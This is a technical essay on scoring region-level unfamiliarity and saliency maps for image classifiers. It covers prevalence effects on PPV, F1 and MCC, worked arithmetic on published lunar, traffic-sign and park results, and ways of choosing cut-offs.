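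The negative class also needs a definition. *PaRCE* evaluates its region maps by comparing unfamiliar pixels first with pixels from wholly familiar pictures, then with the familiar pixels in OOD pictures. On the lunar dataset, its method's false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95 per cent was 6 per cent in the first comparison and 7 per cent in the second. The gap is small, but the second comparison is closer to the task of finding an astronaut in a picture because it tests whether the map separates the astronaut from the surrounding ground.

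### Scoring explanations on mosaics

*Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (Fresz, Loercher and Huber, 2024) applies the same formulas to prediction saliency maps without labelling any pixels. It builds on *Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases* (Arias-Duart and colleagues, 2021), which introduced tests on mosaics. A mosaic is a two-by-two grid with two images from a target class, such as tabby cats, and two from other classes, such as sports cars. The evaluator uses the method to explain the model's score for "tabby". If the model can distinguish the classes, most of the evidence for "tabby" should lie in the two cat pictures.

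Many saliency methods give each pixel an attribution, a signed value that is positive if the pixel supports the target class and negative if it counts against it. Fresz and colleagues define the four quantities by adding up the attribution in each part of the mosaic instead of counting pixels. The table uses invented amounts and shows negative attribution as absolute values.

| | Positive attribution | Negative attribution |
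|---|---|---|
| On the target images | 60 (TP) | 10 (FN) |
| On the other images | 20 (FP) | 30 (TN) |

Precision (PPV) is then 60/80, or 75 per cent. This is the original Focus score, which uses only positive attribution. Including the negative amounts also gives a sensitivity (TPR) of 60/70, or 86 per cent, and a specificity (TNR) of 30/50, or 60 per cent. Accuracy is 90/120, or 75 per cent, and F1 is 80 per cent.

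The formulas are the same, but the quantities mean different things. In the lunar example, a false negative is an unfamiliar pixel that the method doesn't flag. In a mosaic, it is attribution with the wrong sign, and a pixel with no attribution doesn't enter any of the four sums. Sensitivity therefore doesn't measure how much of the cat pictures the map covers. Fresz and colleagues point out that a method could get perfect scores by assigning relevance to a single pixel, even though such an explanation would be useless.

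Of the eight explanation methods tested on mosaics from ImageNet, four produce only positive attribution, so only precision could be computed for them. The results for the other four show why one score isn't enough. B-cos networks, which have a built-in explanation method, had high precision but a specificity near zero, because they produced hardly any negative attribution. None of the methods did well on every score. For ResNet50, one of the two types of network tested, even the highest average specificity on the full set of ImageNet classes was below 0.6.

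Fresz and colleagues also checked whether the ranking of the four methods was consistent across mosaics. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when all the rankings match and about 0 when they are random. For ResNet50 on mosaics of two very similar breeds of mountain dog, alpha was 0.98 for sensitivity and 0.24 for precision. Despite its high alpha, sensitivity may still be a poor measure of explanation quality. A method that produces almost no negative attribution gets a sensitivity near 1 wherever it puts the positive attribution, so the rankings could agree because the methods differ consistently in their balance of positive and negative values.

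A low mosaic score can come from a good model with a poor explanation method, or from a poor model that the method explains faithfully. Fresz and colleagues therefore recommend considering the score together with the model's performance. Conversely, a method can get a high score for marking the background if all the pictures of a class share a background that occurs in no other class. A person looking at the map would still see that the model has learned the wrong cue.

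The mosaic test measures whether a map finds evidence for a chosen class, so a high score doesn't show that the map can find unfamiliar regions. An evaluator could adapt the test by putting one picture from a held-out class among three familiar ones and treating attribution on the new picture as correct. This would avoid the need to draw outlines, but it would also count the picture's ordinary background as unfamiliar. The seams and reduced context could also make the whole mosaic unlike the training data.

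### Attribution amounts with a pixel mask

If pixel labels are available, attribution amounts can be used without mosaics. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, use "soft" versions of precision and recall (another name for TPR). Let a be a pixel's attribution, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and let g be 1 for pixels in the mask and 0 elsewhere. Then:

Soft precision = sum of |a × g| / sum of |a|

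Soft recall = sum of |a × g| / sum of |g|

If every flagged pixel in the lunar example has a value of 1 and every other pixel 0, these formulas return the ordinary precision of 40 per cent and recall of 70 per cent. If the 280 correct pixels keep a value of 1 but the 420 incorrect ones have only 0.5, soft precision rises to 280/490, or 57 per cent. Giving each of the 9,180 remaining familiar pixels a barely visible value of 0.02 then lowers it to 42 per cent, because soft precision includes faint errors that a cut-off would remove.

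Soft recall divides by the size of the mask, so a map can't get a high value by marking a single pixel. But it is sensitive to scaling. If one correct pixel is ten times as bright as the others, dividing by the maximum shrinks all the other values to a tenth, and soft recall falls from 70 to about 7 per cent. Soft precision hardly changes, because scaling affects its numerator and denominator equally.

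These scores suit AttributionLab because Zhang, Li and their colleagues built both the images and the network by hand. Their main network identifies the dominant colour in an image by counting coloured pixels. Every pixel in the mask is equally relevant to its output, so a correct map gives them all equal values. But an astronaut's reflective visor may be much less familiar to a classifier than a grey boot, and soft recall would penalise a map for showing that difference.

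Taking absolute values in the formulas also hides sign errors. The DeepSHAP method correctly highlighted the coloured patches but gave both positive and negative values to neighbouring pixels of similar colour. To detect such errors, Zhang and colleagues also compute the scores separately for each sign, comparing positive attribution with the pixels that should support the predicted class and negative attribution with those that should count against it.

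## Scores when unfamiliar regions are rare

In the worked example, most of the lunar map's flags are wrong because the astronaut fills only 4 per cent of the picture. If the astronaut filled 20 per cent, most of the flags would be correct at the same TPR and FPR.

### Predictive values from Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule converts TPR into PPV, but it also needs FPR and the prevalence, p, which is the share of pixels that are unfamiliar. Correct flags make up a share TPR × p of all pixels, and incorrect flags a share FPR × (1 − p). PPV is the correct flags divided by all flags:

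PPV = TPR × p / [TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)]

The same reasoning for the unflagged pixels gives:

NPV = TNR × (1 − p) / [TNR × (1 − p) + FNR × p]

The table applies both formulas to a 10,000-pixel image, with TPR fixed at 70 per cent and FPR at 4.375 per cent, as in the worked example.

| Prevalence | Unfamiliar pixels | Correct flags | Incorrect flags | PPV | NPV | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
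| 20% | 2,000 | 1,400 | 350 | 80% | 92.7% | 90.5% |
| 4% | 400 | 280 | 420 | 40% | 98.7% | 94.6% |
| 1% | 100 | 70 | 433 | 14% | 99.7% | 95.4% |

PPV falls from 80 to 14 per cent even though the map detects unfamiliar pixels exactly as well as before. NPV and overall accuracy rise over the same range, so a paper reporting only those two would seem to show an improvement.

Odds make the effect of prevalence easier to see:

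PPV / (1 − PPV) = (TPR / FPR) × p / (1 − p)

The likelihood ratio, TPR/FPR, is 16 here, so a flag multiplies the odds that a pixel is unfamiliar by 16, whatever the odds were before. At a prevalence of 1 per cent, the odds rise from 1:99 to 16:99, still far below even. A PPV of 80 per cent at that prevalence would require a likelihood ratio of 396. With the same TPR, the map could then flag no more than 0.18 per cent of the familiar pixels.

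This calculation assumes that TPR and FPR don't change as the region shrinks. *Bayesian analysis of the prevalence bias* (2021) treats both rates as independent of prevalence, which is true if only the numbers of familiar and unfamiliar pixels change. But a distant astronaut is harder to detect than a near one, since a segmentation algorithm may merge a few grey pixels with the soil. Across the six models in *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024), TPR fell and TNR rose as the positive class became rarer, but both were steadier than PPV and NPV at extreme prevalences. PPV fluctuated heavily when positives were few.

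Prevalence in a test set may have little relation to prevalence in use. Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, note that prevalence in many medical datasets depends on how many healthy controls the researchers included. A test set of pictures chosen for containing astronauts has the same problem, because a rover would mostly see empty ground.

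### What an uninformative map would score

A PPV or NPV means little without knowing what a useless map would score on the same pictures. If a map flags pixels at random with probability q, TPR and FPR both equal q, so the likelihood ratio is 1, PPV equals the prevalence, and NPV equals one minus the prevalence. Two other useless maps are the empty map, which flags nothing, and the full map, which flags everything.

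| Score | Random flags | Empty map | Full map |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR | q | 0 | 1 |
| TNR | 1 − q | 1 | 0 |
| PPV | p | undefined | p |
| NPV | 1 − p | 1 − p | undefined |
| Overall accuracy | qp + (1 − q)(1 − p) | 1 − p | p |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| F1 | 2qp / (q + p) | 0 | 2p / (1 + p) |
| MCC | 0 | 0 by convention | 0 by convention |

The formula for the Matthews coefficient gives 0/0 for the empty and full maps. In *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, Chicco and Jurman (2020) justify setting the coefficient to zero in these cases by replacing the empty cells of the confusion matrix with a tiny number and letting that number approach zero.

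F1 has no fixed baseline. A map that flags every pixel gets an F1 of 7.7 per cent when 4 per cent of the pixels are unfamiliar, and 79 per cent when 65 per cent are. An F1 of 70 per cent would therefore be a strong result on the first kind of image but worse than flagging every pixel on the second.

In the worked example, NPV is 98.7 per cent against a baseline of 96, and PPV is 40 per cent against a baseline of 4. The PPV is ten times what random flags would achieve, even though it is much lower than the NPV. Chicco and colleagues give a more extreme case, a test for a disease that affects one person in a thousand. The test detects 99 per cent of the sick and clears 95 per cent of the healthy, yet only about 2 per cent of the people who test positive are ill. A positive result still makes illness 19 times as likely as before. A doctor could use such a test to decide who needs further examination,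 but not to diagnose anyone.

### Results of the five methods

Pohland and Tomlin calculated each score for every test picture and averaged the results. On the lunar pictures, reconstruction loss came first on all five accuracy measures.

| Lunar pictures | Time (s) | Overall accuracy | TPR | TNR | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image cropping | 1.539 | 71.27% | 70.01% | 72.97% | 26.48% | 92.03% |
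| Segment masking | 0.151 | 84.01% | 33.07% | 92.99% | 65.06% | 87.62% |
| Pixel perturbation | 0.116 | 83.53% | 29.74% | 92.57% | 59.22% | 87.02% |
| Competency gradients | 0.070 | 82.16% | 51.32% | 87.59% | 64.44% | 91.01% |
| Reconstruction loss | 0.081 | 96.16% | 88.87% | 98.83% | 93.53% | 95.95% |

On the speed-limit signs, reconstruction loss again came first on every accuracy measure except TPR, where competency gradients did slightly better.

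| Speed-limit signs | Time (s) | Overall accuracy | TPR | TNR | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image cropping | 24.27 | 22.21% | 54.37% | 21.08% | 2.30% | 93.06% |
| Segment masking | 5.17 | 47.57% | 20.32% | 48.44% | 4.55% | 92.14% |
| Pixel perturbation | 5.16 | 83.76% | 32.24% | 85.51% | 12.77% | 97.33% |
| Competency gradients | 0.319 | 83.98% | 60.99% | 84.85% | 12.76% | 98.41% |
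| Reconstruction loss | 0.109 | 92.19% | 58.14% | 93.43% | 26.20% | 98.44% |

In the park, neither of the two leading methods was clearly better, so Pohland and Tomlin also tested the average of their maps.

| Park pictures | Time (s) | Overall accuracy | TPR | TNR | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image cropping | 0.261 | 37.82% | 48.48% | 17.20% | 53.51% | 15.73% |
| Segment masking | 0.301 | 34.51% | 29.00% | 43.60% | 44.73% | 24.73% |
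| Pixel perturbation | 0.330 | 37.67% | 22.47% | 67.14% | 27.76% | 30.48% |
| Competency gradients | 0.130 | 77.13% | 81.13% | 69.52% | 81.99% | 71.86% |
| Reconstruction loss | 0.053 | 75.56% | 79.35% | 73.81% | 84.53% | 67.49% |
| Gradients and reconstruction averaged | 0.183 | 80.09% | 90.26% | 62.33% | 81.22% | 79.73% |

### Estimating prevalence from the tables

The tables don't include the prevalence, but a reader can estimate it. Overall accuracy is an average of TPR and TNR, weighted by the shares of unfamiliar and familiar pixels:

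Accuracy = TPR × p + TNR × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives:

p = (TNR − accuracy) / (TNR − TPR)

For competency gradients on the lunar pictures, this is (87.59 − 82.16) / (87.59 − 51.32), or 15.0 per cent. All the methods used the same pictures, so the result should be the same for every row of a table.

| Prevalence estimated from (our arithmetic) | Lunar | Signs | Park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image cropping | 57% | 3.4% | 66% |
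| Segment masking | 15% | 3.1% | 62% |
| Pixel perturbation | 14% | 3.3% | 66% |
| Competency gradients | 15% | 3.6% | 66% |
| Reconstruction loss | 27% | 3.5% | 32% |
| Gradients and reconstruction averaged | – | – | 64% |

Most rows agree. The other three differ because the formula is exact for counts from a single picture or from all the pictures together, but only approximate for averages over pictures. The error matters most when TPR and TNR are close, because the formula divides by the difference between them. For cropping on the lunar pictures, they are less than three points apart. A prevalence of 15 per cent would imply an accuracy of 72.5 per cent. The published accuracy is 71.3 per cent, and this gap of about one point raises the estimated prevalence to 57 per cent.

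Reasonable working values are therefore 15 per cent for the lunar pictures, 3.5 per cent for the signs and 65 per cent for the park. The lunar value also fits the range of 12 to 17 per cent from the ten prediction saliency methods that Pohland and Tomlin ran on the same pictures. All these values are our own approximate calculations, not published figures.

### Comparing the results with the baselines

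On the signs, a map that marked nothing would have an overall accuracy of about 96.5 per cent. All five methods scored lower, and the best, reconstruction loss, reached 92.19 per cent. Reconstruction loss still has some use, since it found 58 per cent of the digit's pixels and its PPV was more than seven times the prevalence. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure for a target this small.

The NPVs on the signs are all high, but so is the baseline, at about 96.5 per cent. Pixel perturbation is barely above it, at 97.33 per cent. Image cropping (93.06 per cent) and segment masking (92.14 per cent) are below it, so the pixels they left unflagged were about twice as likely to belong to the 2 as pixels picked at random. Segment masking flagged 52 per cent of the familiar pixels but only 20 per cent of the unfamiliar ones, so reversing its flags would have given a better map.

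On the lunar pictures, an empty map, which flags no pixels, would be about 85 per cent accurate, and only reconstruction loss clearly beats it. Masking and perturbation score within two points of the empty map, and the prevalence of unfamiliar pixels is too uncertain to tell whether they are better or worse. Their accuracy comes largely from flagging few pixels, and each misses about two-thirds or more of the unfamiliar ones.

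PPV on the lunar data would also be lower in use if few pictures contained anything new. If only one picture in ten did, prevalence would drop from 15 to 1.5 per cent. With the same TPR and FPR, Bayes' rule then gives a PPV of 54 per cent instead of 93 for reconstruction loss, and 6 per cent instead of 42 for competency gradients. The published PPV for gradients is 64 per cent rather than 42 because it is an average of per-image ratios, which need not match the ratio calculated from average rates. The real drop might be smaller, since a system that makes a map only when the competency score is low would skip many of the pictures with nothing new in them.

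Most pixels in the park are unfamiliar, so the baseline is a map that flags every pixel, which would have an accuracy and a PPV of about 65 per cent. Competency gradients and reconstruction loss beat this baseline by more than ten points on both measures. The other three methods have PPVs below the baseline and accuracies between 34 and 38 per cent, close to the accuracy of a map that flags nothing.

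Reconstruction loss's NPV of 67.49 per cent in the park is much more informative than perturbation's 97.33 per cent on the signs, because the baseline in the park is only 35 per cent. A pixel in the park has a 65 per cent probability of being unfamiliar, which falls to 33 per cent if reconstruction loss leaves it unflagged. On the signs, the probability falls only from 3.5 to 2.7 per cent for pixels that perturbation leaves unflagged.

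Prevalence also affects whether combining the two leading methods is worthwhile. Pohland and Tomlin report that averaging their maps raises overall accuracy to over 80 per cent. The combined map flags more pixels than reconstruction loss alone, which raises TPR by nearly 11 points and lowers TNR by more than 11. This improves accuracy because most of the pixels are unfamiliar. Balanced accuracy is slightly higher for reconstruction loss alone (76.6 per cent) than for the combination (76.3). If the same rates held at the lunar prevalence of 15 per cent, reconstruction loss would have an accuracy of 75 per cent and the combination 67.

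### Comparing test sets with different prevalences

Pohland and Tomlin conclude that all five methods are much more precise at finding unfamiliar objects and places than at finding parts of an unseen class, but the difference in PPV mostly reflects how large the targets are. Reconstruction loss, for example, has a published PPV of 94 per cent on the lunar pictures, 85 per cent in the park and 26 per cent on the signs, where the no-information values are 15, 65 and 3.5 per cent respectively.

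The likelihood ratio avoids this effect because it depends only on TPR and FPR. A value of 1 means that a flag carries no information, and a value below 1 means that flagged pixels are less likely to be unfamiliar than unflagged ones.

| Likelihood ratio, TPR/FPR (our arithmetic) | Lunar | Signs | Park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image cropping | 2.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Segment masking | 4.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Pixel perturbation | 4.0 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
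| Competency gradients | 4.1 | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| Reconstruction loss | 76 | 8.8 | 3.0 |

The lunar pictures are still the easiest, but the signs and the park swap ranks for every method except masking. A flag from reconstruction loss is stronger evidence on a sign than in the park. Competency gradients do about equally well on the signs and the lunar pictures, despite published PPVs of 13 and 64 per cent. The evidence that unseen classes are especially difficult is therefore weak. However, the ratios don't account for missed pixels, and both leading methods find a larger share of the unfamiliar area in the park than on the signs.

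In *PaRCE*, Pohland and Tomlin report false positive rates at a TPR of 95 per cent, which don't depend on prevalence either. Within OOD pictures, their method's rate was 7 per cent on the lunar set, 54 per cent on the signs and 94 per cent in the park. With the prevalences estimated above, these rates correspond to PPVs of about 71, 6 and 65 per cent. The park map is hardly better than random, since it flags 95 per cent of the unfamiliar pixels and 94 per cent of the familiar ones, and its PPV is roughly the prevalence. Yet that PPV is about ten times the PPV on the signs, where the false positive rate was much lower.

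The park was difficult, but another method in the paper did better there than Pohland and Tomlin's own. Student-Teacher Feature Pyramid Matching, an anomaly localization method, had a false positive rate of 39 per cent. Pohland and Tomlin attribute their method's poor result to the segmentation algorithm. On the signs, the lowest false positive rate was 44 per cent, for a method called PaDiM. At a prevalence of 3.5 per cent, even that rate produces about 13 incorrect flags for every correct one.

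### A ranking that changes with the score

Prevalence can also affect which method ranks first on a single test set. The table gives scores and ranks on the lunar pictures. The first F1 column uses the published averages for PPV and TPR. The second uses the PPV calculated from the published rates with Bayes' rule at a prevalence of 15 per cent.

| Lunar pictures (derived except for accuracy) | Overall accuracy | Balanced accuracy | F1, published PPV | F1, PPV from Bayes' rule |
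|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image cropping | 71.3% (5th) | 71.5% (2nd) | 38.4% (5th) | 43.3% (3rd) |
| Segment masking | 84.0% (2nd) | 63.0% (4th) | 43.9% (3rd) | 38.3% (4th) |
| Pixel perturbation | 83.5% (3rd) | 61.2% (5th) | 39.6% (4th) | 34.6% (5th) |
| Competency gradients | 82.2% (4th) | 69.5% (3rd) | 57.1% (2nd) | 46.3% (2nd) |
| Reconstruction loss | 96.2% (1st) | 93.9% (1st) | 91.1% (1st) | 90.9% (1st) |

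Image cropping changes rank the most between metrics. It flags about a third of all pixels, including 70 per cent of the unfamiliar ones and 27 per cent of the familiar ones. It ranks last on overall accuracy because familiar pixels make up 85 per cent of the total, so errors on them dominate the score. It ranks second on balanced accuracy, ahead of competency gradients. It ranks last again on F1, when computed from the published averages, because most of its flags are wrong.

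Cropping is in last place by only about a point, just behind perturbation, and it rises to third when the PPV is calculated with Bayes' rule. The order of the methods below first place therefore depends on both the choice of score and how the evaluator combined the pictures. Reconstruction loss ranks first in every column, so it is the best of the five on this set regardless of those choices.

### The dispute over the Matthews coefficient

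Researchers disagree about whether any single score is reliable when one class is rare, and most of the debate is about MCC. Chicco and Jurman recommend MCC over accuracy and F1 for every binary classification with a fixed cut-off. They argue that it is high only if a classifier gets most of the positives and most of the negatives right.

One of their invented examples has 91 sick patients and 9 healthy people. The classifier identifies 90 of the sick patients but also labels all 9 healthy people as sick. Its accuracy is 0.90, its F1 0.95 and its MCC −0.03. A map that flags nearly the whole picture would get similar scores when almost all of the picture is unfamiliar. In another example, with 11 sick patients and 89 healthy people, the classifier identifies only 2 of the sick patients. Accuracy is again 0.90, but F1 is 0.29 and MCC is 0.31. F1 is therefore a reasonable warning of poor classification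 when positives are rare, but not when they are the majority.

Chicco and Jurman also ranked five classifiers on gene data from 62 people, 40 of whom had colon cancer. A nearest-neighbour classifier came first on accuracy and F1, with a TPR of 0.92 and a TNR of 0.52. Gradient boosting came first on MCC, with a more balanced TPR of 0.85 and TNR of 0.69. This supports MCC over accuracy and F1, but not over balanced accuracy, because gradient boosting also came first on balanced accuracy (0.77, against 0.72 for the nearest-neighbour classifier).

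*On the performance of Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) for imbalanced dataset* (2020) concludes from experiments and analysis that MCC deteriorates seriously on imbalanced data and is unsuitable for measuring accuracy there, contrary to the common view that it suits such data. *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* also finds that MCC is lower when the classes are imbalanced.

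The algebra supports the critics on this point. Chicco and colleagues show that MCC can be written in terms of TPR, TNR, the prevalence p and the share f of pixels that the map flags:

MCC = (TPR + TNR − 1) × √[p(1 − p) / f(1 − f)]

The first factor, called bookmaker informedness, doesn't depend on prevalence and carries the same information as balanced accuracy. The square root varies with prevalence, so for the lunar map, with a TPR of 70 per cent and an FPR of 4.375 per cent, MCC falls from 0.69 at a prevalence of 20 per cent to 0.50 at 4 per cent and 0.30 at 1 per cent.

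Chicco and colleagues advise against using MCC to compare results from different datasets. In their example, classifier A has a TPR and TNR of 0.7 on a balanced dataset, and classifier B has a TPR and TNR of 0.8 on a dataset with 5 per cent positives. A's MCC is 0.4 and B's is 0.3, although B would do better on either dataset. The same argument rules out comparing MCCs between the lunar pictures, the signs and the park.

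They still defend MCC as the default metric within a single dataset. A high MCC guarantees that TPR, TNR, PPV and NPV are all high, whereas a high balanced accuracy guarantees only three of the four. When positives are rare, the one not guaranteed is usually PPV.

Their examples show how much the choice of score depends on what the evaluator wants to know. In the rare disease example, informedness is 0.94 and MCC is 0.14, and they call the classifier objectively well informed. In another example, the negative class is rare. The classifier gets 90 per cent of each class right, but only 9 of its roughly 10,000 negative predictions are correct. Balanced accuracy is 0.9 and MCC is 0.03, and they call balanced accuracy misleading. As the paper points out, the two cases are nearly the same with the classes swapped. In both, the classifier separates the classes well, but most of its predictions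 of the rare class are wrong.

The two sides therefore agree that MCC depends on prevalence but disagree on whether a score should. The dependence is a defect if the aim is to measure how well a map separates unfamiliar pixels from familiar ones, but essential if the aim is to predict how far an operator can rely on the flags. *Bayesian analysis of the prevalence bias* makes the second point about TPR and FPR, which give only a partial view because they don't vary with prevalence. Together with the prevalence and the total number of pixels, however, they are enough to reconstruct all four counts.

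Even within one dataset, an MCC ranking holds only for prevalences close to the one tested. *Never mind the metrics* (2022) shows that, on a plot of TPR against FPR, all points with the same MCC lie on an ellipse whose shape changes with prevalence. Two maps with the same MCC at one prevalence may therefore have different MCCs at another.

For example, the published rates for the lunar results give competency gradients an MCC of 0.36 and image cropping 0.33 at a prevalence of 15 per cent. If half of the pixels were unfamiliar and the rates stayed the same, cropping would score 0.43 and competency gradients 0.42. Neither difference is large, but the order reverses even though the maps are the same. Evaluators who rank methods by MCC should therefore use test pictures with about the same prevalence as the pictures the system will process. If that prevalence is unknown, they can calculate MCC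 from TPR and TNR at several plausible values and check whether the ranking holds.

The argument extends to scores that need no cut-off. *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC* (Chicco and Jurman, 2023) proposes MCC as the standard in place of AUROC, while *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* favours AUROC because it varies less with prevalence. This makes AUROC useful for comparing methods between test sets, but an operator can't work out from AUROC alone what share of the flags will be wrong.

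## Choosing a cut-off, or scoring the map without one

An unfamiliarity map gives each pixel a score, but counting true and false positives requires classifying each pixel as flagged or not. The evaluator therefore needs a cut-off to calculate TPR and PPV, and both change when the cut-off moves. The table shows the map from the worked example, with 400 of 10,000 pixels on the astronaut, at three invented cut-offs. The middle row repeats the earlier counts.

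| Cut-off | Flagged pixels | Correct flags | TPR | FPR | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 150 | 140 | 35% | 0.1% | 93% |
| 0.5 | 700 | 280 | 70% | 4.4% | 40% |
| 0.2 | 2,300 | 380 | 95% | 20% | 17% |

With a cut-off of 0.8, nearly every flag is correct, but the map misses most of the astronaut. Lowering the cut-off to 0.2 captures nearly all of the astronaut, but five out of six flags are then wrong.

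Pohland and Tomlin don't state in their paper which cut-off produced the published rates, so anyone repeating the test would have to look for it in their public code. They probably didn't flag the same share of pixels with every method. At a prevalence of 3.5 per cent, the results on the speed-limit signs imply that reconstruction loss flagged about 8 per cent of all pixels, competency gradients 17 per cent and image cropping 78 per cent (our arithmetic).

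These differences affect the ranking. Competency gradients had a higher TPR on the signs than reconstruction loss (61.0 against 58.1 per cent), but they also flagged more of the familiar pixels (15.2 against 6.6 per cent). If reconstruction loss kept its flags and added random ones until its FPR was also 15.2 per cent, its TPR would be 62.0 per cent. Lowering its cut-off would normally do better than adding random flags, so the gradients' only first place on this set probably comes from flagging more pixels. In the park, the same adjustment raises reconstruction loss to 80.6 per cent, just below the gradients' 81.1, so we can't tell from the published rates which method has the better map there.

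### Ways to set the cut-off

The simplest procedure is to apply one fixed cut-off score to every picture. This works best when the score can be interpreted on its own. *Competency-Aware Planning for Probabilistically Safe Navigation Under Perception Uncertainty* (2024) describes a robot route planner that samples possible paths and discards any whose lowest regional competency score is below a threshold. Because these scores estimate a probability, an operator can reasonably discuss whether the threshold should be 0.5 or 0.9. The raw outputs of reconstruction loss and competency gradients have no common scale, so a good cut-off for one does not help in choosing a cut-off for the other.

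A score on a probability scale still needs testing. In *PaRCE*, Pohland and Tomlin adjust one parameter until the average competency score on held-out familiar images is as close as possible to the classifier's accuracy on them. This corrects the average but doesn't guarantee that the classifier is correct 30 per cent of the time when the score is 0.3. The adjustment also uses no unfamiliar regions.

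Another procedure flags the top k per cent of pixels in each picture. It works whatever scale the scores use, but it fixes the number of flags in advance. If k is 5, it flags 500 pixels in a picture of 10,000. Even if the scores rank the pixels perfectly, PPV can't exceed 80 per cent when the unfamiliar region is an astronaut of 400 pixels, and TPR can't exceed 25 per cent when the region has 2,000 pixels.

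Faruqui and Dubey (2026), in *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*, keep the top 50 per cent of the pixels in prediction saliency maps of chest X-rays. They tried other values and chose 50 because the results were more promising. Tied values are another problem, because the maps come from Grad-CAM, an established saliency method that sets all negative values to zero. If more than half of a map is zero, the median is also zero, and the published formula, which keeps every pixel at or above the median, flags the whole image.

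Otsu's method derives a cut-off from the scores of each picture. It tries every way of dividing the pixels into a low group and a high group, and chooses the one that maximises

w₀ × w₁ × (m₁ − m₀)²

where w₀ and w₁ are the two groups' shares of the pixels and m₀ and m₁ are their average scores. The method needs no labels and works well when the scores form two clear groups of similar size. It can fail badly when the unfamiliar region is small. Suppose that the familiar pixels have scores spread evenly from 0 to 0.4, and an astronaut covering 4 per cent of the picture has a score of 0.6 throughout. A cut-off of 0.5 would separate the two perfectly. Otsu's method instead puts the cut-off at about 0.22 and flags 46 per cent of the picture, because splitting the large background in half increases the formula's value more than separating the small astronaut.

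An evaluator can also flag whole segments, such as the segment with the highest value or every segment above a fixed score. Four of the five methods give all pixels in a segment the same value, so any cut-off on their maps flags whole segments. In a picture with 12 segments, changing the cut-off can produce at most 13 different sets of flags, and a small change may add thousands of pixels. If the segmentation algorithm has merged the astronaut with 2,000 pixels of soil, no cut-off can separate them.

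The last procedure uses familiar validation images that the model didn't see in training. The evaluator computes their maps, collects all the pixel scores and takes a high quantile as the cut-off. If it is the 99th percentile, the map will flag about 1 per cent of the pixels in new familiar images, as long as those images resemble the validation images. This sets the FPR in advance without labelled unfamiliar regions. The evaluator still needs labels to measure the TPR at that cut-off.

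An FPR of 1 per cent is an average across all pictures. If each picture has 10,000 pixels, it could mean 100 scattered flags in every picture, or 5,000 flags in one picture out of 50 and none in the rest. If an operator cares how often a familiar picture causes any alarm, the evaluator can take the highest score in each validation image and use the 95th percentile of those maxima as the cut-off, so that about one familiar picture in 20 contains a flag.

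A method may also wrongly flag a larger share of familiar pixels in pictures that contain something new. On the lunar pictures in *PaRCE*, with the cut-off set to catch 95 per cent of the unfamiliar pixels, PaDiM, an anomaly localization method, flagged 7 per cent of the pixels in wholly familiar pictures and 9 per cent of the familiar pixels in OOD pictures.

### Flags in a wholly familiar picture

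Some of these procedures always flag something, even in an empty picture. Taking the top 5 per cent of pixels in an empty lunar landscape flags 500 pixels, all of them false positives. Taking the segment with the highest value always flags a segment. Otsu's method splits the scores into two groups however little they vary. If the scores in an empty picture are spread evenly from 0 to 0.1, it sets the cut-off at 0.05 and flags half the picture.

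Rescaling each map to run from 0 to 1 has the same effect, which is easy to overlook because the cut-off still looks like a fixed score. Suppose an astronaut typically scores 0.8, while an empty landscape scores between 0.01 and 0.03. A fixed cut-off of 0.2 correctly flags nothing in the landscape. If the evaluator first divides each map by its maximum, the lowest score in the landscape becomes 0.33, and the same cut-off flags every pixel. Min-max rescaling, which subtracts the minimum and then divides by the range, turns 0.01 into 0 and 0.03 into 1. A cut-off of 0.2 then flags everything that originally scored at least 0.014. With either kind of rescaling, the highest score in each map becomes 1, so any cut-off up to 1 flags at least one pixel.

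The habit of rescaling each image's map separately comes from work on prediction saliency, where it does less harm. *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020) lists how five methods set their cut-offs, and all five rescale each map by its maximum or by min-max. Their task is to locate an object that the image is known to contain, so some region should always stand out. That assumption doesn't hold for unfamiliarity maps, because an image may contain nothing unfamiliar.

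A test set in which every picture contains something unfamiliar won't reveal the problem, so the evaluator should add wholly familiar pictures and report the share of their pixels that the map flags. Pohland and Tomlin's procedure reduces the problem in use because it looks for regions only when the competency score of the whole picture is low. One version of the planner in *Competency-Aware Planning for Probabilistically Safe Navigation Under Perception Uncertainty* also uses regional scores only in that case. The map can still flag familiar regions when the whole-picture score is wrongly low.

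### Tuning on the test labels

An evaluator who tries many cut-offs on the test pictures and reports the best result will usually overstate how well the method would do on new pictures, because part of the best cut-off's advantage is luck with the test set. If ten cut-offs are equally good, and chance shifts each measured score independently with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score will be about 4.6 points too high on average.

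Research on weakly supervised object localization faced this problem earlier. There, a model learns only from labels for whole images, such as "duck", and must then show where the object is. The labelled outlines are supposed to be used only for testing. *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* found that researchers had nevertheless used the test set to choose settings for some earlier methods, and had set the cut-off for one by looking at a few results. It calls such tuning a form of "implicit full supervision", because the tuning uses location labels that the methods were said not to need. For two of the five methods, it lists the cut-off in the published code as unknown.

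*Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (2020) shows why a single cut-off for all methods isn't a fair alternative. One method's rescaled map had a sharp peak on a duck's face, while the maps of two others spread their values over the body. A cut-off of 0.2 would select regions of very different sizes from these maps. A new method can look better than an old one merely because its distribution of scores suits the cut-off.

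When the evaluation instead used measures without a preset cut-off, the methods' scores on ImageNet did not differ significantly, though their best cut-offs were different. One such measure, MaxBoxAcc, is the share of objects located correctly with a bounding box at whichever cut-off works best. Finding that cut-off still requires the test labels. This is reasonable for comparing maps, since every method gets the same advantage, but the score overestimates how well a method would perform in use.

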